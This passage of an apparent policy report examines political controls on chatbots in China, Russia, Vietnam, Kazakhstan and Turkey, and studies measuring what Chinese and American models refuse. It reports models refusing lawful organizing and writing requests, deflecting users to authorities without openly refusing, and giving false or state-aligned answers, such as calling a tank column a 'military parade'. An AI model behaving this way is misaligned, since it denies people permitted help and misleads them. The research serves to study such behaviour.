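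The first bank contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the core socialist values and discrimination groups. The second contains questions it should not refuse, with at least 20 on each of a set of subjects that includes China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. To pass under Appendix B, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second, with at least 300 drawn from each.

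The average refusal rate can also hide a model's refusal to discuss a particular subject. If the second bank contains 500 questions and only the minimum of 20 about China's political system, those 20 make up 4% of it. A model that refused only those 20 would average about 12 refusals in a sample of 300 and would probably pass. It could not refuse every question on all nine Chinese subjects and still pass, because they account for at least 180 questions.

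Even when a model must answer a question about the political system, its reply fails the main test if it harms the national image or undermines social stability. The safest reply is an answer in the terms the government prefers, rather than a refusal or a frank account. The standard contains no model answers, so each company has to work out those terms for itself.

The maker of a specialized product, such as a medical chatbot, may leave irrelevant subjects out of the second bank but should then put them in the first. A medical chatbot may therefore have to refuse a question about the political system that a general chatbot must answer.

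### Watching users and filing the results

After launch, the company must screen what users type, using keywords, software classifiers or other means. It must also announce a rule for acting against people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information, for example by suspending the service. The standard lets the company set the threshold, but its predecessor, a technical document called TC260-003, required companies to act after three such inputs in a row or five in a day, according to CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The company also has to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

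The 2025 standard extends supervision to models that run on a phone or other device. Providers must check output with keyword lists, keep safety logs on the device, and allow the logs to be uploaded when the device goes online or exported locally. These requirements apply to providers, so they do not cover published weights that people run without one.

The start-up then files its service through the local office of the CAC. For the assessment that went with this filing, TC260-003 let a company test its own product or hire an outside assessor. The report needed at least three signatures, from the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment, although one person could sign in two capacities. A company that missed some requirements could explain why and report partial compliance. The numerical requirements were therefore less strict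 than they look, but named managers had to sign the report, which gave companies another reason to block too much.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call on an already filed model had completed registration, a simpler local procedure. Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Many products have reached the market under these rules, but the totals do not show how many companies gave up or what the others changed to get through.

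### Dangers that are not on the list

The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention weapons that can cause mass casualties or AI that humans cannot control. An answer explaining how to make a nerve agent would presumably fall under terrorism, national security or the catch-all item for other illegal content. But the standard requires at least 50 test questions about discrimination by occupation and none about biological or chemical weapons.

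The 2024 document went slightly further. Under its general provisions, providers were to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and consider whether people could use their models to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test or pass mark for these risks, so a company could comply by paying attention to them. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

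Chinese officials may still care about both dangers despite its removal. The standard covers consumer services, and officials discuss both dangers in other documents, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 text also includes some technical safety measures, such as checks for hidden backdoors in models and extra protection for services used in critical infrastructure. But companies prepare for the tests they face. A developer that followed the standard exactly would have thousands of data points on whether its model insults particular groups or endorses separatism, and possibly none on whether it helps with a pathogen or resists shutdown.

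### New rules and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Since the Interim Measures, Chinese regulators have mostly added rules for particular uses of AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, which leaves the existing laws on cybersecurity and data as the foundation. China had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced that entry in 2025 with a more general commitment to legislate on AI.

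The lawmakers instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendments added an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. They also raised the law's maximum fines, to as much as 10 million yuan in the gravest cases. The higher fines matter for chatbots because the Interim Measures rely on that law for their penalties. Party media have promoted the same legal foundation. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article on AI and cybersecurity law from Guangming Daily, the Party's newspaper for intellectuals, which the Party's theory journal Qiushi reprinted.

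A mandatory standard on labeling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Labels help people recognize fraud and fakes and help the authorities trace rumors. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox (also called Maoxiang) and the image generator Dreamina for failing to label content properly. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported that the CAC cited the Interim Measures, the Cybersecurity Law and the labeling rules. China Daily reported that local officials summoned the operators, issued warnings and ordered them to fix the problem.

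The rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover companions and other services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists duties that have little to do with politics. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that the content comes from an AI, tell them after every two hours of continuous use how long they have been talking, and step in when someone appears suicidal. The highest fine, 200,000 yuan, applies to violations that endanger life and health and cause harm.

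The same rules contain the usual political bans and add some that the Interim Measures lack. Services may not promote "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own, incite "group confrontation", or conduct illegal religious activities. A service must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds could equally reflect a fear of mobilization or a wish to protect lonely teenagers. The rules exclude ordinary question-and-answer services and work assistants, where users would more naturally look for political information, which suggests that dissent was not the drafters' main concern.

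Enforcement often takes the form of campaigns. In February 2026 the CAC began a monthlong campaign around the Spring Festival. Its targets included AI misuse, misinformation and the malicious incitement of negative sentiment (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). A longer campaign followed in the spring. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes coordination with the Ministry of Public Security and lists breaches of privacy and intellectual property among the targets. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the campaign was planned to last four months and also covered the poisoning of training data and security threats from AI agents.

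Large companies also came under investigation. On 6 July the CAC announced the first results of an investigation of AI applications involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security*, 2026). In June it penalized several online accounts for spreading false military information made with AI. According to Jiang's *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (2026), the regulator complained that the material misled the public and damaged the military's image. The second complaint could also apply to true information, which can damage an army's image too.

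Yicai Global (2026) reported that between January and May the CAC removed more than 520,000 fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos and penalized over 68,000 accounts. That effort covered video labeling in general, so the figures are not a count of AI offenses.

### How much the texts reveal about fear

A ban on inciting subversion is weak evidence that the government fears subversion by chatbot, because such bans are boilerplate. TC260-003 took its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from general rules on online content that predate ChatGPT, and an official with no particular worry about AI would probably have copied the same list. The choices that the drafters made specifically for AI are better evidence of the government's concerns about it, such as the exemption for unreleased systems, the reporting duties they added to the final text and the double quota of keywords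 for the core socialist values.

The coordination theory predicts tighter limits on organizing than on opinion, and the texts only partly support it. Whether a service must undergo an assessment depends on its capacity for mobilization. But the lists of banned content deal mostly with what a text expresses, and help with organizing is not among the 31 risks. Read literally, the standard would require a chatbot to help with a lawful petition, because the request is neither extreme nor an invitation to produce illegal information. A cautious developer could still refuse by arguing that a petition might undermine "social stability", a phrase vague enough to leave the decision to the company.

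It is also hard to tell from the written rules how often officials apply them. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The enforcement cases that the CAC publicized in 2026 mostly involved labels, fraud and false information, and few were openly about political speech by a chatbot. Political violations may be rare because companies deal with them before launch, or the regulator may handle them quietly or care about them less than the texts suggest. A list of rejected filings with the reasons would help decide between these explanations, but the CAC lists only the services that passed.

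## Political controls on AI in other countries

China tests chatbots for political content before the public can use them. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Russia all adopted AI laws between November 2025 and July 2026, and Turkey has used older laws against a chatbot, but none of the four has copied the Chinese system. V-Dem counts all four as autocracies, although only Vietnam is a closed one like China. The Chinese rules are therefore weaker evidence about authoritarian rule in general than they would be if these governments had done the same.

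### Russia's values test

Russia's first AI law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, began to take effect on 1 September 2026. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, lists the conditions for both. A Russian public authority or a Russian citizen without a foreign passport must control the developer, and Russian-owned data centers inside the country must process the requests and store the data. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of its development and be able to reproduce it in full, while a national model may contain foreign components with open-source licenses.

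*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes this as a bargain in which developers who accept the conditions can receive state support and perhaps a protected market, because the government may reserve some uses of AI for sovereign and national models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), the bill's explanatory note mentions mainly state information systems, but the government could add to the list later. Foreign models already in use on 1 March 2027 would be exempt until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

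The values come from a presidential decree. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* quotes part of the list from an earlier draft of the law, including dignity, human rights, patriotism and "service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate". Like the core socialist values, these terms are too vague for a developer to know which answers comply. One assessor might read an answer criticizing the war in Ukraine as an expression of responsibility for the country's fate, while another might read it as a lack of patriotism.

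On 30 November 2026, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published draft rules for the marking. According to *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), a report by the independent channel Дождь (TV Rain), an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test AI models for compliance with traditional values at public expense. Developers would disclose a model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference data, partly using other AI models. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

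Unlike a Chinese company, which writes its own test questions, a Russian developer would face an outside examiner, who is harder to fool. But under the draft, the test tasks would be updated and published no more than once a year. Developers could train their models on the published tasks, and the test could not cover protest slogans invented since the last update. The test is therefore better suited to checking a model's general outlook than to stopping a protest.

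The test is also voluntary. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reports that passing it makes companies eligible for state support and public contracts. A company that wants neither can skip the test, at least until the government restricts that company's market to approved models.

At a conference on 26 November, Vladimir Putin said that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their minds, according to *Путин* (2026), a report in the business newspaper Kommersant. He also warned that outsiders could press a button and make everything stop working. Any government that depends on foreign technology might share this second fear, and Western companies had already pulled out of Russia. The fear about foreign values is closer to regime security. An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the official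 concern with values to the Kremlin's response to the Bolotnaya protests of 2011 and 2012, when large crowds in Moscow challenged an election result and Putin's return to the presidency. If that is right, "traditional values" serve much the same purpose in Russia as "political security" does in China. However, the argument relies heavily on military journals, and those who drafted the AI law may have thought more about industry.

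The law's history offers some support for the political reading. A draft published in March 2026 covered the whole field of AI, and businesses criticized it heavily. In June the government replaced it with a much narrower bill that dropped the detailed rules on liability and a stricter category of "trusted" models. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) notes that the clause on traditional values had also drawn questions, but it survived. Chinese regulators made a similar choice in 2023, when they relaxed the technical demands of their draft and kept the political ones.

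Russia still depends on the foreign technology that Putin warned about. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built one of its main models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and that T-Bank and MTS AI have built theirs on successive versions of Qwen. Sber, the state-controlled bank, says it trains its GigaChat model from scratch, but with a design based on DeepSeek's. Some Russian models may therefore have inherited political tendencies from Chinese training, and a test of Russian values would detect these only where Chinese and Russian values conflict.

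Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying in June that the Russian government was not considering any bans on foreign models. From 6 September, users in 27 regions complained that they could not reach ChatGPT. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) describes tests by the technology site Comss from five connection points in Russia. Each time, something cut the connection before the request reached OpenAI's servers, while the company's other addresses still worked. This pattern suggests deliberate filtering inside Russia, but does not show who was responsible.

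OpenAI does not officially serve Russia. *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude* (Верпета, 2026) quotes a manager at the Russian company MWS AI as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both bar Russian users but do not always enforce the ban. The Russian internet regulator told Агентство «Москва» that it had not restricted DeepSeek. If the state blocked ChatGPT but not DeepSeek, fear of Western influence would explain the difference better than a wish to protect Sber and Yandex, since both companies compete with ChatGPT and DeepSeek alike.

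### Vietnam and Kazakhstan: general AI laws on top of old speech laws

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, resembles the European Union's AI Act more than China's Interim Measures. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, according to the official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before releasing a high- or medium-risk system. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. The provider can usually do this itself, unless the prime minister has listed the system for outside certification. A general chatbot would probably count as medium risk because people might mistake it for a human. Its provider would then need to notify the ministry but not wait for approval.

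Vietnam's AI law does not mention the Communist Party, but it requires AI activities to comply with the constitution, Article 4 of which makes the Party the leading force of the state and society. Article 7 of the AI law bans falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It also bans using AI for anything that other laws prohibit, including Article 117 of the Penal Code, which punishes making or spreading material against the state. If a critic used a chatbot to write a pamphlet, prosecutors could bring charges under Article 117 without using the AI law, so the AI law's mild tone is poor evidence that the government has no political fears about AI.

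Article 7 also prohibits disabling or obstructing the mechanisms for human oversight of an AI system, and providers must design high-risk systems so that people can intervene. These duties concern human control in the strict sense, which China's consumer standard does not cover, and they apply regardless of the political content of a system's output.

Vietnam requires less technical disclosure than the Russian draft. Providers do not have to reveal source code or parameters when explaining how a system works. During an inspection, however, they must hand over training data and system logs, which may include what users typed. Foreign companies can operate in Vietnam, but the provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact there, which gives the authorities someone to pressure.

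Kazakhstan's AI law has been in force since 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"*. EY's *Law on artificial intelligence Kazakhstan* (2025) lists prohibitions similar to the EU's, including bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's age or disability, and social scoring (rating people by their behavior or personal characteristics). The text on zakonpravo.kz also prohibits using biometric data to infer people's political views in order to discriminate against them, which on paper protects dissidents. The same article bans producing and spreading AI output that other Kazakh laws forbid, so, as in Vietnam, the limits on political speech depend mainly on laws that are not about AI.

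Kazakhstan classifies an AI system as high-risk if its disruption could cause an emergency or seriously damage defense, security, international relations or the economy, according to Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers. A chatbot's criticism of the president would not by itself meet that definition. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the new penalties apply to people who mislead others by not disclosing AI-generated content and to certain harms from the use of AI. Political concerns are more prominent in the debate around the law than in these provisions. Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control* reports that a member of parliament, Smyshlyayeva, stressed the importance of systems that operate entirely inside Kazakhstan, in remarks that the outlet placed under the heading of national values.

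### Turkey's action against Grok

Turkey had no AI-specific law when it acted against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions to make it less cautious. Within days it was praising Hitler in English and answering users in Turkish with vulgar insults against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic.

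Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation and asked a criminal court to restrict access under the internet law, citing a threat to public order. The court agreed on 9 July and told the telecommunications authority to carry out the order. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said that the authorities had identified about 50 of Grok's posts. Grok itself remained available, although news reports around the world described a ban. xAI said that it was removing inappropriate posts.

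The authorities could single out posts because Grok replies publicly on X, where each answer has its own address. They could not have done this to a private chatbot conversation. To control such conversations, a government that relies on blocking finished content would have to act against the whole service or make the developer retrain the model, as China does.

Grok's insults against President Erdoğan were crude, and a platform in any country might have deleted them. But Article 299 of Turkey's penal code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, and prosecutors have used it against political criticism as well as abuse. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a conviction under this article had violated freedom of expression and indicated that Turkey should change the law. Turkey had not done so when Grok began insulting Erdoğan.

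Grok also insulted Polish politicians that week, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. The Commission could investigate X, but only through a procedure that X could challenge in court. Both governments objected to insults against their leaders, but Turkey obtained a criminal court order within about a day.

### The five states compared

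| State | Does the rule protect the political order? | Approval before release? | Foreign models blocked? | Who is liable? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, by name | Assessment and filing for services that can shape opinion or mobilize people | Yes, if they break the rules | The provider, as producer of the content | Yes, mostly over labels, fraud and false information |
| Russia | Indirectly, through "traditional values" | No, but a values test for privileged status | No legal ban; signs of interference with ChatGPT | Not settled: the law sets no penalties yet | Too early: the main duties begin in March 2027 |
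| Vietnam | Through national security and other laws | Only for high-risk systems, often by self-assessment | No, but some providers need a local contact | Offenders; for damage by a lawfully run high-risk system, first the organization using it | Too early: existing systems have until March or September 2027 |
| Kazakhstan | Through security and other laws | No general license | No general ban | Owners and users, through fines | Fines introduced; no prominent political case |
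| Turkey | Yes, through laws on insult and public order | None under the laws used against Grok | Selected answers only | Unclear for a chatbot's own words | Yes, against Grok in 2025 |

### Whether democracies do the same

Democracies also put pressure on AI companies over political content, so the controls described above may have less to do with autocracy than they seem to. India is the example closest to the Chinese method. In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Entrepreneurs protested, and on 15 March a new advisory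 dropped the permission requirement and instead told platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

The permission rule lasted two weeks, and its legal force was doubtful from the start. Still, an elected government had responded to an unflattering answer about its leader by demanding approval before release. By the measure used here, V-Dem, India has been classified as an electoral autocracy in recent years, a label its government rejects. The episode may therefore support the link between autocracy and control rather than weaken it.

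In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it cited "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. A vendor that failed to comply could lose its contract and have to pay for the removal of its system. The order demanded neutrality while taking a side in a political dispute. Like Russia, it attached ideological conditions to public contracts. A company that changed its model to keep a federal contract might also change it for its other users.

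The American and Russian controls differ mainly in reach. The American order applied to what agencies buy and expressly advised caution about regulating models in the private market. Vendors could comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give a model. The Russian government can reserve whole areas of use for approved models, and Kuteynikov and Popovets report that it involved the FSB, the domestic security service, in drafting the test. An American chatbot may also insult the president, since the First Amendment protects such criticism and courts can enforce it against the government.

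In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, elections and public security. These categories are vague enough to raise concerns about censorship, as the Chinese list does. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. But platforms must also protect freedom of expression and media pluralism, so removing too much can itself be a violation. Users can contest a removal through the platform, an independent dispute body or a court. Some European countries also limit criticism of politicians by punishing insults to them, as Germany does under section 188 of its criminal code.

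Both kinds of state therefore use vague wording, and officials in both get angry at chatbots. The states differ more in what an affected company or citizen can do next. An opponent of the American order can sue, publish the complaint and campaign to replace the president. A Chinese developer whose filing fails has little public recourse, and its users may never learn why the service did not launch.

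### Several patterns, and China as an unusual case

The five autocracies control AI in at least four ways. China screens services before release and holds providers responsible for every output. Russia offers funding and market access to developers who accept its values. Vietnam and Kazakhstan regulate AI much as Europe does and rely on older laws to punish dissent. Turkey has let a foreign chatbot operate but has gone to court over particular answers. All five have laws that punish some political speech that most democracies protect.

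China's reliance on that background is typical, but almost everything it has added is unusual. None of the other four countries has quotas of political test questions or weekly keyword updates. Vietnam's requirement to notify the ministry before release is the closest to China's filing procedure, but it concerns a system's risk level rather than its political content. Part of the difference may be that China has many competitive developers and can exclude those that refuse its terms, whereas a country that depends on foreign models would lose useful services by imposing the same conditions. Russia's reliance on Qwen shows how difficult foreign models are to replace.

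The evidence for the theories of authoritarian rule is mixed. They predict that governments will block foreign models they cannot correct, but three of the four laws and legal systems compared with China's leave such models broadly available, and the evidence from Russia is ambiguous. The coordination theory also predicts that governments will be especially concerned about organizing. Only the Chinese rules single out a capacity for social mobilization, while Putin spoke about minds and values and the Turkish court acted on insults. The other governments may see no need to mention organizing in AI rules because their protest laws already cover it, or they may not yet regard chatbots as tools for organizing.

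Countries' political controls on AI could also become more alike. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad* (2026) reports that Moscow hopes to export its model of state-controlled AI. A buyer without its own developers could then get a chatbot that already meets a foreign government's political requirements, and might only need to change the list of values.

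## Tests of what language models refuse to say or help with

Laws and standards set out what companies should prevent, but a company may do more or less than they require. Researchers can check what a company's models actually refuse by sending them requests and recording the answers. Refusals are easy to count but hard to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model to avoid a subject, the model may have learned little about it, or the model may refuse readily on every subject.

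### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Some questions concerned events censored on Chinese social media, and others came from Human Rights Watch reports for 2015 to 2022. The rest came from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The researchers asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations and counted short answers containing phrases such as "I cannot" or "sorry" as refusals.

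| Model | Developed in | Year of test | Refusals, questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Two versions of Llama 2; GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | United States | 2023, except GPT-4o (2025) | 0 to 2.8% |

Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this. DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within the American range at about 8%. Models also invent facts about harmless subjects, so a false answer is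 weaker evidence of censorship than a refusal.

Chinese training text is censored, so a model might have learned little about a protest even if nobody had instructed it to avoid the subject. Pan and Xu reasoned that if censored training text were the main cause of refusals, Chinese models would refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, where most text is uncensored. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This check isn't conclusive, because a model that learned mainly from Chinese text could have the same gaps when answering in English.

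Another check used 30 less sensitive questions on subjects searchable on Baidu, China's censored search engine. Chinese models refused these far less often than the full set. Poor technology or a general tendency to refuse would have affected both sets alike, so neither can explain the whole gap.

The release dates also hint at an effect of regulation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But it came out of academic research, and its developers may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

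The questions and seven of the nine models date from 2023, and developers have since replaced all nine, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The researchers also queried the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, where extra filters can delete a whole conversation. The most important limitation for theories of authoritarian rule is that the researchers asked only for information, so their results cannot show whether a model treats a request for help with organizing differently from a request for an opinion.

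### Requests that differ in one detail

Liu and colleagues designed an experiment in 2026 to test this. They used newer models: four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small ones with published weights (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B).

They chose 18 policy subjects, such as pension reform, housing prices and rules for online speech. For each subject they wrote 12 versions of a request from an ordinary citizen, by varying three details:

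- the place, which was a pair of cities in China, a pair in a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns;
- the activity, which was either organizing other people (for a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting) or researching and writing something alone;
- the political direction, for or against the government.

The 216 requests were all for lawful, peaceful activities and were all about 55 words long. The Chinese and foreign versions of a request differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so if a model refused one and not the other, neither the activity nor the model's general caution could be the reason. Another 12 requests, about nonpolitical community events such as a charity book drive, tested whether the models refused requests about any kind of organizing.

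The table gives the share of requests that each group refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in invented towns | Organizing | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small, published weights | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Where a request was set affected refusals the most. Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set abroad, as the theories of authoritarian rule predict. They treated invented towns much like real foreign cities, so they were reacting to China and not to place names in general.

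Models also refused requests for help with organizing more often than requests for solitary writing, whether the request supported or opposed the government. The refusal rate rose from 23.6% to 53.7% for requests that supported the government, and from 41.7% to 65.7% for requests that opposed it. For the community events, organizing raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, so a general tendency to refuse requests about organizing explains little of the increase.

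Chinese models refused to help organize support for the government more often (53.7%) than they refused to help one person criticize it (41.7%). This is good evidence for the coordination theory, because censorship aimed only at criticism would have led the models to refuse the criticism more often.

### Criticism that organizes nobody

The same theory fits less well with how often the models refused to help with plain criticism. An essay against a housing policy doesn't organize anyone, yet Chinese models refused about 42% of requests for this kind of writing. The human censors that King and colleagues studied removed only about 10% of critical posts on topics such as food prices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures refusals to help with writing and the other measures removals of existing posts. Still, the chatbots seem to distinguish criticism from organizing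 much less sharply than the censors did.

The Chinese models can generally tell criticism from mobilization, but their refusals do not follow that distinction closely. Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labeled criticism as involving no mobilization about 95% of the time. Doubao refused to classify 62 of 432 items, and all 62 concerned political organizing in China.

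A more likely reason is that the developer has an incentive to block too much. Safety training on other subjects could also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive. Either explanation would help explain why the models refused 23.6% of requests for solitary, pro-government writing, since those refusals serve no obvious interest of the Chinese government.

Many refusals also do not survive a rewording of the request, so they are a greater obstacle to casual users than to determined ones.

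### How much of this is due to regulation

Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison to test whether Chinese models are especially restrictive about politics. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and the suppression of opponents, with 58 comparably harmful nonpolitical requests, on subjects such as hacking. If Chinese models were especially restrictive about politics, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models should have been wider for the political requests. It was 18.4 percentage points wider, but the comparison was inconclusive.

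With only eight models, however, chance could easily produce such a result. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared. The comparison also involved a different kind of request. Someone who wants help rigging an election is closer to a would-be dictator than to a dissident, and a refusal protects the public from the abuse of power. The inconclusive result therefore does not overturn the findings about ordinary citizens, but it does mean that these tests have not shown Chinese models to be more restrictive about politics in general.

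The American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China and practically none set elsewhere. Together, the published rates imply that they refused roughly 44% of the requests to organize in China and almost nothing else. No Chinese regulator approved these models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so something other than Chinese regulation must be able to produce at least a weaker version of the same pattern.

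One possible explanation for the refusals is concern for the user's safety. A model trained on reports of arrests in China might decline to help someone organize there because that person could be arrested. Opposing a government is more dangerous than supporting it, and the results for American models fit this explanation. Organizing in support of a government raised their refusal rate by about 7 percentage points, while organizing against one raised it by about 22. Chinese models may also refuse for this reason, but it can hardly explain why they refused so many requests for individual writing that praised a policy.

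The effect of organizing was about twice as large in the Chinese models as in the American ones, and the Chinese models' overall refusal rate for requests set in China was almost four times as high. Chinese regulation plausibly explains the difference, since it requires developers to keep out content that threatens the political order. But Chinese and American developers also differ in their training text, methods and commercial aims, and an experiment on finished models can't separate the effects of these from the effect of regulation. A developer could do so by training the same model with and without the political rules, but no company has published such a comparison.

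### Deflection in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese, the language most of their users write in. The effect of organizing was almost the same, at 29 percentage points compared with 27 in English. The effect of the place shrank from about 62 points to about 20.

When answering in Chinese, the models often deflected, withholding help without openly refusing it. They might advise a would-be organizer to contact the responsible government office, or give a little help with so many warnings that it was of no use. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only refusals could make the models seem more open about China in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap between China and other places in the Chinese answers, although it remained smaller than in English.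 The coding of the Chinese answers was still preliminary, so the exact percentages may change.

Deflection may suit a company better than refusal. The national standard limits how often a model may refuse the questions it is supposed to answer, and a polite referral to the authorities would probably not count as a refusal. Deflection may also suit the government. Users who are refused know there is something the chatbot won't do and can look elsewhere, but those who follow its advice and file a complaint with the local office may never realize that they had asked for something else.

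### From refusal to the government's version of events

A model can also answer fully but present the subject in the terms the government prefers, which is state-aligned framing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine models that can read images and have published weights. Seven were Chinese, and the other two were Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and a version of Meta's Llama.

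The researchers collected 200 pictures on subjects such as Hong Kong, Taiwan, Xinjiang and the Tiananmen protests, and recorded the facts that an accurate description of each should contain. They varied the pictures and questions to produce 21,708 trials, half in Chinese and half in English. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, decided separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the official account over the documented one. A second AI judge, GPT-5.5, judged all the answers again as a check.

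One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". Neither answer contains an apology or a warning. A search for typical refusal phrases, similar to Pan and Xu's method, found 73% of the refusals in the audit but less than 5% of the state-aligned answers.

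Four of the Chinese models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, released between August 2024 and November 2025. Over that period, refusals became less common and state-aligned framing became much more common.

| Qwen generation | Refusals | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

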